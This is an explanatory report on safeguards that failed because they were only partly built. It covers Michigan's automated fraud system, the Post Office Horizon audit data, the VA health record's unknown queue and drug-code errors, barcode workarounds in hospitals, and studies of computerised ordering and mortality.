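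The usually quoted error rate, 93% in Associated Press (2017), covers fewer than half of the roughly 53,600 cases then known. The final review counted many more cases as decided by computer than the first review did, so the two groups of cases are not directly comparable. The system was very often wrong by all of these measures.

The error rate fell from 93% to under half in the middle row, where staff took part, but this difference does not measure the effect of human review. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives one reason why staff did not do better. In 72% of the reversed cases with some staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged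 a person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. A reviewer who does not check an averaged figure against the actual weeks will probably agree with the computer.

Claimants knew that something was wrong well before the state acknowledged it. The local television station FOX 17 had spent a year reporting on people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars by the time it published *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for the review that produced the 93%, and claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and added a human reviewer, but the state's auditor found in April 2016 that it still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them.

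The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) put refunds at more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the state spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, and describes the MiDAS system as designed to operate without human oversight.

### An identity check with a visible gap

GOV.UK Verify also had low coverage, but its managers could count many of the people it failed to reach. The British government launched Verify in 2016 so that people could use private companies to prove their identity online and access public services. Its planners had expected that 90% of people who tried would succeed. Parliament's auditors found in 2019 that the success rate was 48%. Among claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, only 38% managed to verify their identity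 online. Others had to prove who they were to jobcentre staff.

A shortfall like this means staff must see more people in person. If 48 out of 100 people succeed with an online check instead of the expected 90, staff must see 52 people rather than 10, and a jobcentre that planned for 10 will have queues. The department also saves less, since it pays for both the check and the appointment when someone can't finish online.

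But Universal Credit claimants could prove their identity another way, and the department could tell from a failed online check who needed to. This is a much milder failure than leaving a notice in an abandoned account. Verify's success rate still left out people who gave up before finishing their application.

### Horizon's records as evidence

The Post Office relied on Horizon, its branch accounting system run by Fujitsu, to decide who owed it money and whom to prosecute. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to cover the shortfalls Horizon showed in their accounts. More than 700 of them were wrongly accused between 1999 and 2015, according to *The Horizon Scandal as Socio-Technical Failure* (2026).

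When a sub-postmaster disputed a shortfall, the audit store was supposed to make it possible to work out whether the person or the software had caused it. From 1999, the contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, covering all transactions and events. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for an extract through an Audit Record Query, and Fujitsu could supply a witness statement to go with it in court.

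Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, describes several ways the data fell short of this. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, compiled the account from documents and colleagues' evidence and had no first-hand knowledge of most of the events.

Fujitsu wrote the audit data to tapes at two data centres, so that one copy could replace the other. Both copies of the data for six days in August 2000 were unreadable. Nobody noticed until the Post Office asked for data from that week, and Fujitsu had to admit in May 2001 that it could not supply it. A courier then lost one of the tapes on its way to be examined. A recovery firm found a flaw in the remaining tape itself and would have expected a similar flaw in the lost one. Backups from another server eventually reduced the gap in the data to less than a day.

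The Post Office asked for a process that would alert it to any failure in the audit trail. Fujitsu replied that it could not know whether data was recoverable until someone tried to recover it. By then, Fujitsu had started reading data back immediately after writing it, which catches a tape that is faulty from the start but not one that deteriorates in storage. The companies settled the Post Office's claims for £150,000.

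An extract could also omit data that the archive held. In August 2003 a Fujitsu analyst retrieved a month of records for a branch in Forest Gate, London, as a single task. The volume exceeded the server's limit, and the server dropped 11,135 entries at random, affecting 10 of the 31 days. The analyst then gave a witness statement saying that extracts presented information exactly as the archive held it. In May 2004 a second analyst repeated the work because the first was unavailable for a trial, and a comparison revealed the missing entries. Fujitsu checked data for 16 other branches and found no discrepancies.

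Another fault could keep transactions out of the message store altogether. At the end of each day, one Horizon process locked a branch's message store for 30 seconds. If another process tried to write to the store during that time, it timed out after 10 seconds and discarded the data, but the screen still showed the user that the operation had succeeded. The archive could therefore match the message store exactly and still omit something a sub-postmaster had done. Fujitsu traced the cause in January 2008, after a branch reported an unexplained gain of £465.73, but held back a fix because the problem was rare. It released one that October, after staff had realised that the fault could affect evidence in court.

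The last of these faults left duplicate records in the extracts. When Horizon moved online in 2010, the new extraction software no longer removed them, and about a third of the extracts it had produced by June contained some. Duplicates do a different kind of damage from missing records, because a transaction that appears twice can make a branch's accounts look wrong.

Patterson's statement cannot show how often any of this affected a prosecution. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests for audit data since November 2002 but has not examined each one.

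### Changes that nobody logged

In 2019 the High Court ruled on how Horizon had worked, in a case brought by several hundred sub-postmasters. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that some Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users logged on and off, but not what they did in between.

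Coverage was therefore zero for the actions that mattered. The branch's own transaction log would also have led an investigator who trusted it to blame the sub-postmaster. According to a draft summary from the litigation, later published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a privileged user's change would appear in that log like any normal transaction made at the branch.

Fujitsu knew about these powers. Its internal documents recorded that an entire support team had a role it was not supposed to have. In 2011, the auditors Ernst & Young warned about weak controls. The facts came out fully only when Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence for the sub-postmasters. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the facts from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have told the Post Office everything either.

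How often staff used this access remains uncertain. One expert found that staff had used a particularly powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, which Fraser put at roughly once a day. Fujitsu described this as support work, but nobody could tell from the logs what the work was. Fraser thought the question of frequency was simple, and blamed Fujitsu's inadequate records for the lack of a clear answer.

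Horizon was also designed without a button for disputing a figure, so a sub-postmaster who thought one was wrong could ring a helpline but could not record the disagreement in the software. To keep the branch open, the sub-postmaster had to complete a statement using Horizon's figures, whereas an empty field would at least have shown that the figure was in question. The Post Office argued in court that such statements were settled accounts, but an earlier judgment in the same litigation rejected this argument.

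### Records that went unread or undisclosed

Better logging would have solved only part of the problem, because the Post Office often did not look at the logs it had. It generally relied on management data from other systems, which it could access without going through Fujitsu. According to that data, a sub-postmaster in Lepton reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment in October 2012. He denied it, paid the money and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment.

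The Post Office told the court that it would be disproportionate to check the audit store for every correction to a branch's accounts. It issued more than 100,000 corrections a year, and Fujitsu charged for requests for audit data above an annual allowance. Fraser accepted that management data was good enough for many routine corrections. In a serious dispute, and certainly in a criminal case, he saw no sensible reason not to consult the best evidence available. Yet Fujitsu's closing submission to the public inquiry, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), lists eight people in whose cases the Post Office appears to have obtained no audit data.

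A known fault can also go undisclosed. By January 2009, Fujitsu had drafted two extra paragraphs for its standard witness statement, describing the locking fault and how staff checked for it. It told Post Office security managers about the problem on 7 January. After an exchange with the Post Office's head of criminal law, a Post Office casework manager asked Fujitsu to carry on as usual and leave the paragraphs out, and Fujitsu did.

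When the Post Office made that request, nobody had finished checking whether the fault had affected the evidence. Four weeks later, Fujitsu reported that it had reviewed 195 requests for data and found 27 instances of concern, none of which had affected the branch's transactions or balancing. If that is right, the fault may have done little damage to those cases. But defendants and courts did not get to judge that for themselves, and improving the software would not have changed this.

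The duplicates caused similar hesitation inside Fujitsu. As Patterson recounts, a commercial director wrote in June 2010 that he did not want to tell the Post Office it couldn't rely on branch figures, because the Post Office might then delay accepting the new system. An engineer replied that the Post Office needed to know as soon as possible because the data was being used in prosecutions. Fujitsu told the Post Office five days later, and the two companies then found that affected data had gone to defence experts in two court cases.

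Incomplete logging only partly explains the convictions. The gaps made it harder to prove a sub-postmaster's innocence, and failing to consult the data, or to disclose faults in it, made the remaining evidence look stronger than it was.

The public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon system held its last hearing on 17 December 2024. Ward (2024) reported in *'There is no justice without accountability'* that the Post Office, its former chief executive Paula Vennells and Fujitsu all apologised, and each blamed the others. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) has tracked the inquiry's recommendations since March 2026 and was last updated in October.

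### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries and courts are unusually good at finding out who knew what, because they can obtain internal documents and question people about them. The Fujitsu submission names nine Post Office witnesses who denied in their written statements that they had known of faults in Horizon or related systems but, after seeing documents from the time, accepted that they had. A survey of Post Office staff would not have uncovered this. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in drawing attention to these changes of account, but the transcripts are public, so readers can check them.

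Inquiries can use the same powers to uncover a mechanism that outsiders could hardly have guessed. For example, a 10-second timeout inside a 30-second lock explains how a transaction could vanish while the screen showed success. This one example is enough to show that a partly built safeguard can fail in this way.

It is much harder to tell from inquiries how often partly built safeguards cause harm. If 200 public bodies go live with an unfinished log and five of them end up before an inquiry, the inquiry reports will describe unfinished logs in all five failures. The reports would look the same whether the other 195 logs had done no harm or 100 of them had hurt people who never found out. Scandals come to an inquiry because they are large or because the victims are persistent. The sub-postmaster in Lepton could afford a forensic accountant to argue over £76.09, and Fraser pointed out that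 the Post Office would otherwise have kept the money.

An agency can produce better figures by reviewing every case. HMCTS did this with its 3,011 notifications, and Michigan with tens of thousands of fraud findings, so both can report the number of failures and the total number of cases. These figures each cover one system over one period, so they don't show how common such failures are across governments.

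Inquiries also often lack a baseline. Fujitsu argued that the evidence did not allow a clear conclusion about whether Horizon led to more prosecutions, partly because the records were incomplete. The available figures suggested that prosecutions rose between 1996 and 1999, before Horizon, and then stayed fairly constant. Fujitsu was defending itself, and a constant total could hide a change from guilty defendants to innocent ones. Still, the case shows that an inquiry can conclude little about rates if nobody kept good records beforehand.

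Poor records also weaken the inquiry itself, because an organisation with poor logs may leave little evidence of what those logs missed. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch, over a shortfall from early 2004. The inquiry later asked Fujitsu for the original log behind a page of evidence in his case, dated 2 February 2004. The original was gone, and Fujitsu had been deleting audit data after a fixed period, first 18 months and later seven years. A search found one CD of data from the branch, but the data began on 12 March.

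Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how officials responded to early warnings. The concern about notifications at Derby stands out now because notifications later failed, but the same evaluation said that the system was generally working, and large projects produce many warnings about problems that never occur. Knowing how often similar warnings in other projects proved correct would help in judging how much weight HMCTS should have given this one. *The Horizon Scandal as Socio-Technical Failure* compares Horizon's failures with established security and auditing standards, and concludes that following them could plausibly have detected or reduced most of the failures. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference. Testing it would require evidence from systems that followed the standards, and inquiries rarely examine such systems.

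## Safety investigations in hospitals

Fujitsu has not examined each of its 2,400 or so requests for Horizon data to see how faults in the data affected the case. Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) came closer after new software lost thousands of doctors' orders. They reviewed patients' records and judged, order by order, whether the delay had hurt anyone.

VA runs hospitals and clinics across the country for former members of the armed forces. On 24 October 2020 its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first to use a new electronic health record made by Cerner, which Oracle has since bought. Doctors use the record to write notes and to order scans, referrals and appointments. Orders that the software could not deliver went into a list called the unknown queue, where someone was supposed to find and correct them. But the staff in Spokane had not heard of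 the queue and could not open it.

### Why doctors saw a successful order

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General, explains how orders went missing. A doctor who wanted to see a patient again opened an order and chose a clinic from a drop-down list. Cerner maintained a table in the software that matched each kind of order with the locations able to receive it, but the drop-down list did not use this table and showed every location in the facility. Orders for matched locations reached the clinic's staff, who booked the patient. If the doctor chose an unmatched location, the software accepted the signature and showed the order as successfully entered, but put it in the unknown queue instead of sending it to the clinic.

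When a doctor made the same mistake in VA's old record system, the system showed an alert and would not accept a signature until the order was valid. The person best placed to correct the order therefore learned of the problem immediately. The new system left the correction to whoever read the queue, and nobody in Spokane was reading it.

The hidden queue was better than discarding undeliverable orders, since staff could never have recovered discarded ones, but it was worse than refusing them, as the old system did. The queue may also have made refusal seem unnecessary, because the software could now store those orders.

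Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported a lost order to Cerner's service desk. The next day the service desk found more than 2,000 other lost orders, which staff had created by retyping radiology orders from the old system. The problem was discovered quickly for a silent failure, but doctors still had no warning on their screens and could keep choosing unmatched locations. VA did not email the Spokane centre instructions for its staff about the queue until September 2021.

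Cerner and VA disagree about who knew of the queue before the launch. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with it on a help forum since at least 2014. Cerner produced documents stating that a VA leader had approved its use in January 2020. But that leader and the leader's supervisor both told the inspectors they had not heard of it before the launch. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA information it could act on. Even if someone did approve the queue at a meeting, the design relied on a person reading it every day, and nobody had been given that job.

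### How many patients came to harm

Between October 2020 and June 2021, the software failed to deliver 11,043 orders in Spokane. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as heart tracings and follow-up appointments. In June 2021, VA clinicians began reviewing orders from the queue. They made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm.

| Level of harm | Cases | VA's definition |
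|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in his sixties with depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted his medication and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the queue, so nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line from a park and said he planned to kill himself with a razor. An ambulance took him to a hospital, which admitted him. An appointment might not have prevented the crisis, but it would have given a psychiatrist a chance to notice that he was getting worse.

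The lower harm categories also include long delays. In one case that VA classed as minor harm, a doctor ordered diabetes education and treatment in March 2021 for a patient whose blood sugar was out of control. The appointment took place in May 2022, after another order. By then the patient had also been diagnosed with chronic kidney disease caused by diabetes.

Clinicians found harm in about 12% of their assessments, but the rate may differ across all the undelivered orders. If they chose the orders most likely to matter and missed no other harm, the rate across all 11,043 would be about 1.3%. If the orders they reviewed were typical, it would be close to 12%. Among the missing court notifications in England and Wales, about 3% led to known disruption. The two reviews defined harm differently, so comparing them shows little more than that a lost message is often harmless and occasionally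 serious.

The reviews also took up time that clinicians could have spent with patients. The first round took more than 400 hours, and a second check by physicians took almost 56. A manager estimated that staff in Spokane then spent 597 hours completing the review and acting on the orders.

### Repairs and a disputed figure

In September 2021 Cerner finished removing unmatched locations from the drop-down list. In February 2022 it added an alert for doctors who chose one anyway, about 16 months after VA had stopped using a system that already had such an alert. Until 11 March 2022, VA staff could not produce a list of queued orders themselves and relied on a Cerner employee to send one every day.

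These repairs reduced the problem but did not end it. The inspectors ran their own report on 16 May 2022 and found 206 orders in the queue. On 23 June the official in charge of the new record system told them that the work was complete and the queue held 28 orders on average, but that morning the inspectors had found 522 across six medical centres.

The two figures probably describe different things. In a written reply, VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, gave 28 as Cerner's average for Spokane alone during May, and said Spokane had five orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. Staff there had been clearing the queue for more than a year, while two of the other sites had been using the system for 12 days. The official's figure may have been accurate for Spokane, which had the most practice, but it was a poor measure of how the safeguard worked across all the sites.

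A month later, Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that hundreds of orders had still been in the queue in July and that Oracle's leaders had confirmed the software needed further updates. VA staff expected that every new site would need to monitor the queue daily for at least its first year. This matters for more hospitals now because VA, after pausing most launches in 2023, introduced the system at 13 sites in 2026, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*.

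### The department's objections

Remy accepted the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of their account. He argued that the radiology orders, about 77% of the total, should not count as unfilled. He wrote that most VA medical centres do not let clinicians schedule radiology, so these were orders for walk-in patients that clinicians had created by mistake. The inspectors replied that radiology staff still had to deal with each one to make sure patients got the right care. If Remy is right, the number of patients who might have missed care is much smaller than the total suggests. His argument would barely reduce the count of 149 harms, because clinicians identified those by looking at what had happened to individual patients.

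He also blamed most unfilled orders on human error, such as data entry mistakes. Choosing an unmatched clinic was a mistake in a narrow sense, but VA OIG rejected his explanation because a careful doctor had no way of knowing the clinic was unmatched. The software offered it as an option and then reported success.

Remy's request for a baseline has more merit. He wanted to know how many orders had gone unfilled in the old system and how much work it took to correct them. The inspectors refused to make the comparison because the old system did not let doctors sign invalid orders. That answer covers this fault, but orders can go unfilled for other reasons. In late September 2020, for example, a Spokane patient with swollen legs asked for new compression socks. Staff ordered a fitting in the old system, but nobody had scheduled it when the new system started in late October. They entered the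 order again in December, and it went to the unknown queue. The patient came to urgent care the following May with worse swelling. Staff could still find the order in the old system, but the patient had not got an appointment under that system either. Before-and-after studies, such as those of deaths following the introduction of computerised ordering, are the way to find out whether patients did better or worse overall.

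Remy's letter also contains some of the best evidence that the queue was unfinished rather than a bad idea. When a VA leader asked hospital managers in the Pacific Northwest whether to get rid of it, they firmly opposed doing so. They said the queue made veterans safer now that they knew how to use it. The inspectors thought VA could also improve the queue, rather than simply keep or abolish it. Both views fit a safeguard that did harm while nobody was reading it and became useful once someone was.

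### Wrong drug codes across the country

The unknown queue affected hospitals that had switched to the new record system. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how a later fault weakened a safeguard at the 166 medical centres that had not switched.

When a doctor at one of these centres prescribed a drug, the old software compared it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies, including those on record elsewhere in VA. It took this information from a national database that identified every drug by a code number. The new record system had to send its prescriptions to the same database. From October 2020, a software error in the new system attached the wrong codes to some prescriptions that went through VA's mail-order pharmacies. The patients received the right drugs, and the new system's own records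 were correct. But if one of those patients later visited a hospital that used the old system, the safety check there might compare a new prescription with a drug the patient had never taken.

The error persisted for more than two years. On 31 March 2023, a doctor at a hospital with the old system received a warning about a dangerous interaction between two drugs. Staff saw that the drugs did not interact, investigated, and found the wrong codes by the end of the day. If the error had instead suppressed a warning about a real interaction, the doctor would have seen nothing unusual.

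Before the fault came to light, Oracle had tested the connection using a plan from the VA office in charge of the new system. The tests checked that data travelled from the new system to the database, but not that it was still accurate when hospitals on the old system used it.

Oracle corrected the codes for new prescriptions within a week. Older prescriptions kept the wrong codes in the database, and VA decided to wait for those prescriptions to expire. They belonged to about 120,000 patients, of whom roughly 67,000 had also received prescriptions at hospitals with the old system. VA did not know whether any of these patients had come to harm. The search for the cause also turned up missing, duplicate and incorrect records of drugs and allergies. Since VA could not tell which patients these errors affected, it treated everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new-system hospital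 as at risk, about 250,000 people, most of whom may never have been in danger.

The fallback was for doctors and pharmacists to check for drug interactions by hand. For a patient who already takes 20 drugs, one new prescription means looking up 20 possible interactions, plus any allergies. The first instructions went out on the day staff found the fault, but VA leaders did not set up a way to confirm that frontline staff had received them or were doing the checks. VA later reported that every site had acknowledged a notice sent in June 2023, but this is weak evidence that doctors there were checking prescriptions.

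One case shows how the remaining checks could fail together. In spring 2023 a veteran with a brain injury entered a residential treatment programme at a site with the old system. His body did not make enough of the hormone cortisol, so he needed prednisone every day for life. His latest prednisone prescription was missing from the data available to the site's pharmacist. The pharmacist went through his medication list with him, but not with his wife, who helped him with medicines and memory. A nurse practitioner reviewed the list again on the day he arrived. He answered some of her questions with "I don't know", and his old prednisone prescription seemed to have run out months earlier, so she did not order the drug. She also received a false interaction warning about another drug and overrode it.

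On his fifth day there, the veteran became withdrawn, then angry and faint. He told a nurse that he needed prednisone and managed to bring up the prescription on his phone. Staff called an ambulance, and an emergency room gave him the drug. Two staff members had reviewed his medicines, but both had started from the same incomplete list. Neither had opened a separate read-only viewer that would have shown the prescription.

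### Barcodes on doorjambs

Some faults, unlike those hidden in software, can be seen by watching a ward for long enough. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied a check that many hospitals use when giving drugs. A nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the patient's medication record. If the patient, drug, dose or time looks wrong, the software alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason.

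Between 2003 and 2006 the researchers collected evidence at five US hospitals. At two of them they made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses, on day and evening shifts, in intensive care and on ordinary wards. They also interviewed nurses and managers, sat in on staff meetings, and joined an exercise at one hospital to list every way the process might fail. They analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

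The study found 15 types of workaround. In seven of these, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff added steps that the rules did not allow. Some nurses printed spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, supply cupboards or the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose. Where the computer cart would not fit into a patient's room, a nurse might take the scanner in and leave the cart in the corridor, where a wrong-patient alert could go unseen.

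The researchers traced these habits to 31 causes, many of which were missing parts of the system. The procedure assumed that every drug and every patient had a readable barcode, but wristbands got wet or chewed, and some drugs arrived without a barcode. Some labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it up. Batteries ran flat, and parts of the hospital had no wireless coverage. Other causes had little to do with infrastructure. Wards were short of staff, and some nurses trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the drug's name and dose, as the reliance model would predict.

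Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded giving and 4.2% of the times they had to confirm a patient's identity. The override records give a rough idea of how many overrides were due to missing infrastructure, though an entry can count under more than one cause.

| Reason nurses gave | Patient overrides | Drug overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband barcode missing or unreadable | 3,631 | – |
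| Drug barcode missing or unreadable | – | 5,062 |
| Flat battery, or equipment broken or unavailable | 1,334 | 575 |
| Scanning not possible in that location, including for lack of wireless coverage | 373 | 13 |
| Lost connection to the network | 1 | – |
| Barcode would not scan, cause unclear | 318 | 24,620 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 6,035 | 31,772 |

Missing or damaged wristbands and faulty equipment account for most of the patient overrides. The reasons for the drug overrides are less clear, because in about three-quarters of cases the nurse recorded only that the barcode would not scan.

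An override leaves a record that the check did not happen, and the nurse knows to take more care. Scanning a copied wristband, however, records a successful check, so an auditor relying on the scanning records could not tell whether the barcode was on the patient's wrist or on a door. The figures above therefore overstate coverage if read to mean that scanning worked for nearly 90% of drugs and 96% of patients.

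Koppel and colleagues did not measure medication errors, so their study cannot show that the workarounds outweighed the benefits of scanning. They report that in one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change their actions, for example by fetching a different drug. Some workarounds may also help the patient, as when a nurse gives an urgent drug without stopping to find a working scanner. The barcode check probably prevented many mistakes, though it made a few new ones possible.

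Hospitals have not fully solved these problems. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists network connections, device supply, and unusable barcodes on drugs and wristbands among the obstacles.

### What observers see that incident reports miss

A nurse may scan copied wristbands hundreds of times and still give the right drug to the right patient, with nothing to report, before picking up the wrong copy, but an observer can see the risk the first time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The drug's label was smudged, so the nurse copied the label from the ordering software, which bypassed the check.

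Staff may also redefine an error so that they do not have to report it. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of nurses who did this.

Even a good incident report can fail to show how widespread a problem is. In January 2023, a report at VA's centre in Columbus, Ohio, described a confusing button. Nurses clicked "complete" when they had finished reviewing a patient's medicines, but the click marked the prescriptions themselves as finished, and the software cancelled them without telling the doctors. When managers searched the records, they found more than 1,000 cancelled orders affecting nearly 550 patients. The report was one of 566 pharmacy-related safety reports that VA OIG examined from the centre's first 11 months with the new system. A simple count would have given it the same weight as a report about a single patient.

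Observing people shows both what they do and why. In the override records that Koppel and colleagues studied, only one patient override named a lost network connection, but the problem also came up in their observations, interviews and staff meetings. No override reason covered carts that were too bulky to take to the bedside. Managers working only from the records might have missed the need for smaller carts and concluded that nurses needed more training.

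The method is slow, so researchers can watch dozens of drug rounds while a computer logs hundreds of thousands of doses. The nurses in the 2008 study also knew they were being watched, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual and led the researchers to undercount workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how a Dutch team later tried to avoid this problem by disguising the purpose of its observations at four hospitals.

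An observer watching a doctor in Spokane would have seen a correctly completed order and a message that it had gone through, so observing the ward would not have uncovered the unknown queue. To find the fault, someone had to check with the clinic whether the order had arrived.

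## Before-and-after studies of medical ordering and video hearings

When VA's deputy secretary asked how many orders had gone unfilled in the old record system, he was requesting a baseline. A before-and-after study provides one by measuring the same outcome in the same place before and after a change.

Suppose 28 in every 1,000 patients died in the year before a hospital installed new software, and 40 in every 1,000 died in the year after. The software accounts for all 12 extra deaths per 1,000 only if the death rate would otherwise have stayed the same. A bad flu season or a decision to accept sicker patients could also have raised the rate. Sometimes the other changes between the two periods are very large. *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* compared two periods in a children's intensive care unit, which moved and grew from 30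 beds to 72 between them.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as how ill each patient was. They can also measure the outcome every month for years to see whether it was already rising before the change. A comparison group that the change did not affect helps most. If an outcome rises by 50% in the affected group and 10% in the comparison group, the change accounts for about 40 percentage points of the rise, provided the outcome would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups.

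Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. If a hospital launches new software and moves its drug supplies in the same week, the study measures the combined effect. This makes unfinished support hard to study, since it is usually introduced on the same day as the technology it was meant to support.

### Three children's hospitals

With computerised order entry, doctors type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper, and the software can check for mistakes. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 review of studies in adults, found that computerised ordering was associated with about half as many preventable drug injuries as paper ordering. Most of the studies used before-and-after designs.

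Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to a commercial ordering system over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the switch had reduced deaths among children who had arrived from other hospitals and needed orders immediately. The study covered 1,942 children. Of those who arrived in the 13 months before the switch, 2.80% died, compared with 6.57% of those who arrived in the five months after it. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). If transfers arrived at a steady rate, about 540 of the children came after the switch and about 35 of them died, compared with an expected 15 at the old death rate.

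These five months were a short period and ran through the winter. The season is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *CODE PINK* (The Hospitalist, 2006) reports that deaths were also higher when Han and colleagues compared matched five-month periods.

A children's hospital in Seattle installed the same system and got a different result. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) studied 2,533 patients in a 20-bed intensive care unit with about 1,100 admissions a year, and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Deaths fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop.

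Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford began using computerised ordering in 2007, and Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that deaths fell by 20% afterwards. Their study covered nearly 100,000 discharges between January 2001 and April 2009, according to California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds*. In the 18 months after the launch, there were 36 fewer deaths than expected, or about two fewer per 1,000 discharges. These figures imply roughly 144 deaths, compared with 180 expected from the earlier rate. A count of that size can easily vary by 24 in either direction by chance, so the real fall could have been anywhere from about 7% to 33%, even if the prediction of 180 was exactly right.

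| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 emergency transfers | 2,533 intensive care patients | Nearly 100,000 discharges from the whole hospital |
| Time covered | 13 months before, 5 after | More than two years in all | More than eight years, about 18 months of it after |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | Fell slightly | Fell by 20% |
| Uncertainty | Odds ratio between 1.94 and 5.55 | Consistent with no change | Fall of roughly 7% to 33%, from chance in the count alone |

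Other safety improvements could explain Stanford's result. The hospital had set up rapid response teams in 2005, and Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* reports that deaths fell after that and again after the new ordering system. The researchers controlled for several variables, but a hospital that makes one large safety improvement is probably making others too.

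The three results also conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different patients. If a quarter of the children in an intensive care unit are emergency transfers, and their death rate rises by 3.8 percentage points, as it did in Pittsburgh, the rate for the whole unit rises by only about 0.9 points. In a study the size of Seattle's, with a death rate near 4%, chance alone can produce a difference of 1.5 points. An overall figure could therefore hide serious harm to the children who most needed fast treatment. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) brought together seven experts to comment on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies, and concluded that the two were "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable", because the study designs and the ways the hospitals had introduced the system differed so much.

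### What was missing in Pittsburgh

A child arriving in Pittsburgh by emergency transfer might need several drugs within minutes. Staff could not enter orders in advance because the software did not accept orders for a child the hospital had not yet registered. The doctor had no working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations) and had to enter each order separately. In an interview for Relias Media's *Study*, Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's authors, said that an order could take 10 to 20 clicks. A nurse then had to activate the order, and a pharmacist had to process it before the nurse could get the drug. The record was locked while the pharmacist worked on it. Staff had also lost access to drugs they used to keep near the bedside, and the computer sometimes seemed to freeze.

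All this took doctors and nurses away from the child. The people in the room could see the delays, unlike the lost orders in Spokane's unknown queue. But they had little choice except to wait, because the hospital was sending every order through the new system for its error checks.

Some of these problems came from missing parts, such as registration before arrival and working order sets, which would have let doctors prepare. The checks by the nurse and the pharmacist were finished and worked as intended, but they were too slow for a child who needed a drug immediately. That makes them closer to a badly designed safeguard than a partly built one. A faster network would have stopped the screen from freezing but would not have removed either check.

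The missing parts partly explain why Pittsburgh and Seattle got different results. Both hospitals used the same software, so software alone cannot be the reason. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that leaders from the two hospitals had conferred before Seattle's launch. Stanford had even more help. In Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE*, Longhurst said that staff there met every six months with 15 other children's hospitals on the same system to share order sets and lessons. Orders also reached the pharmacy, laboratories and radiology faster than before. Keene and colleagues found no change in deaths among 1,291 children in intensive care, and credited careful preparation, tailoring to each unit and extensive technical support. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* summarises that study, and reports that Del Beccaro and colleagues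 also thought implementation was the main reason for the different death rates.

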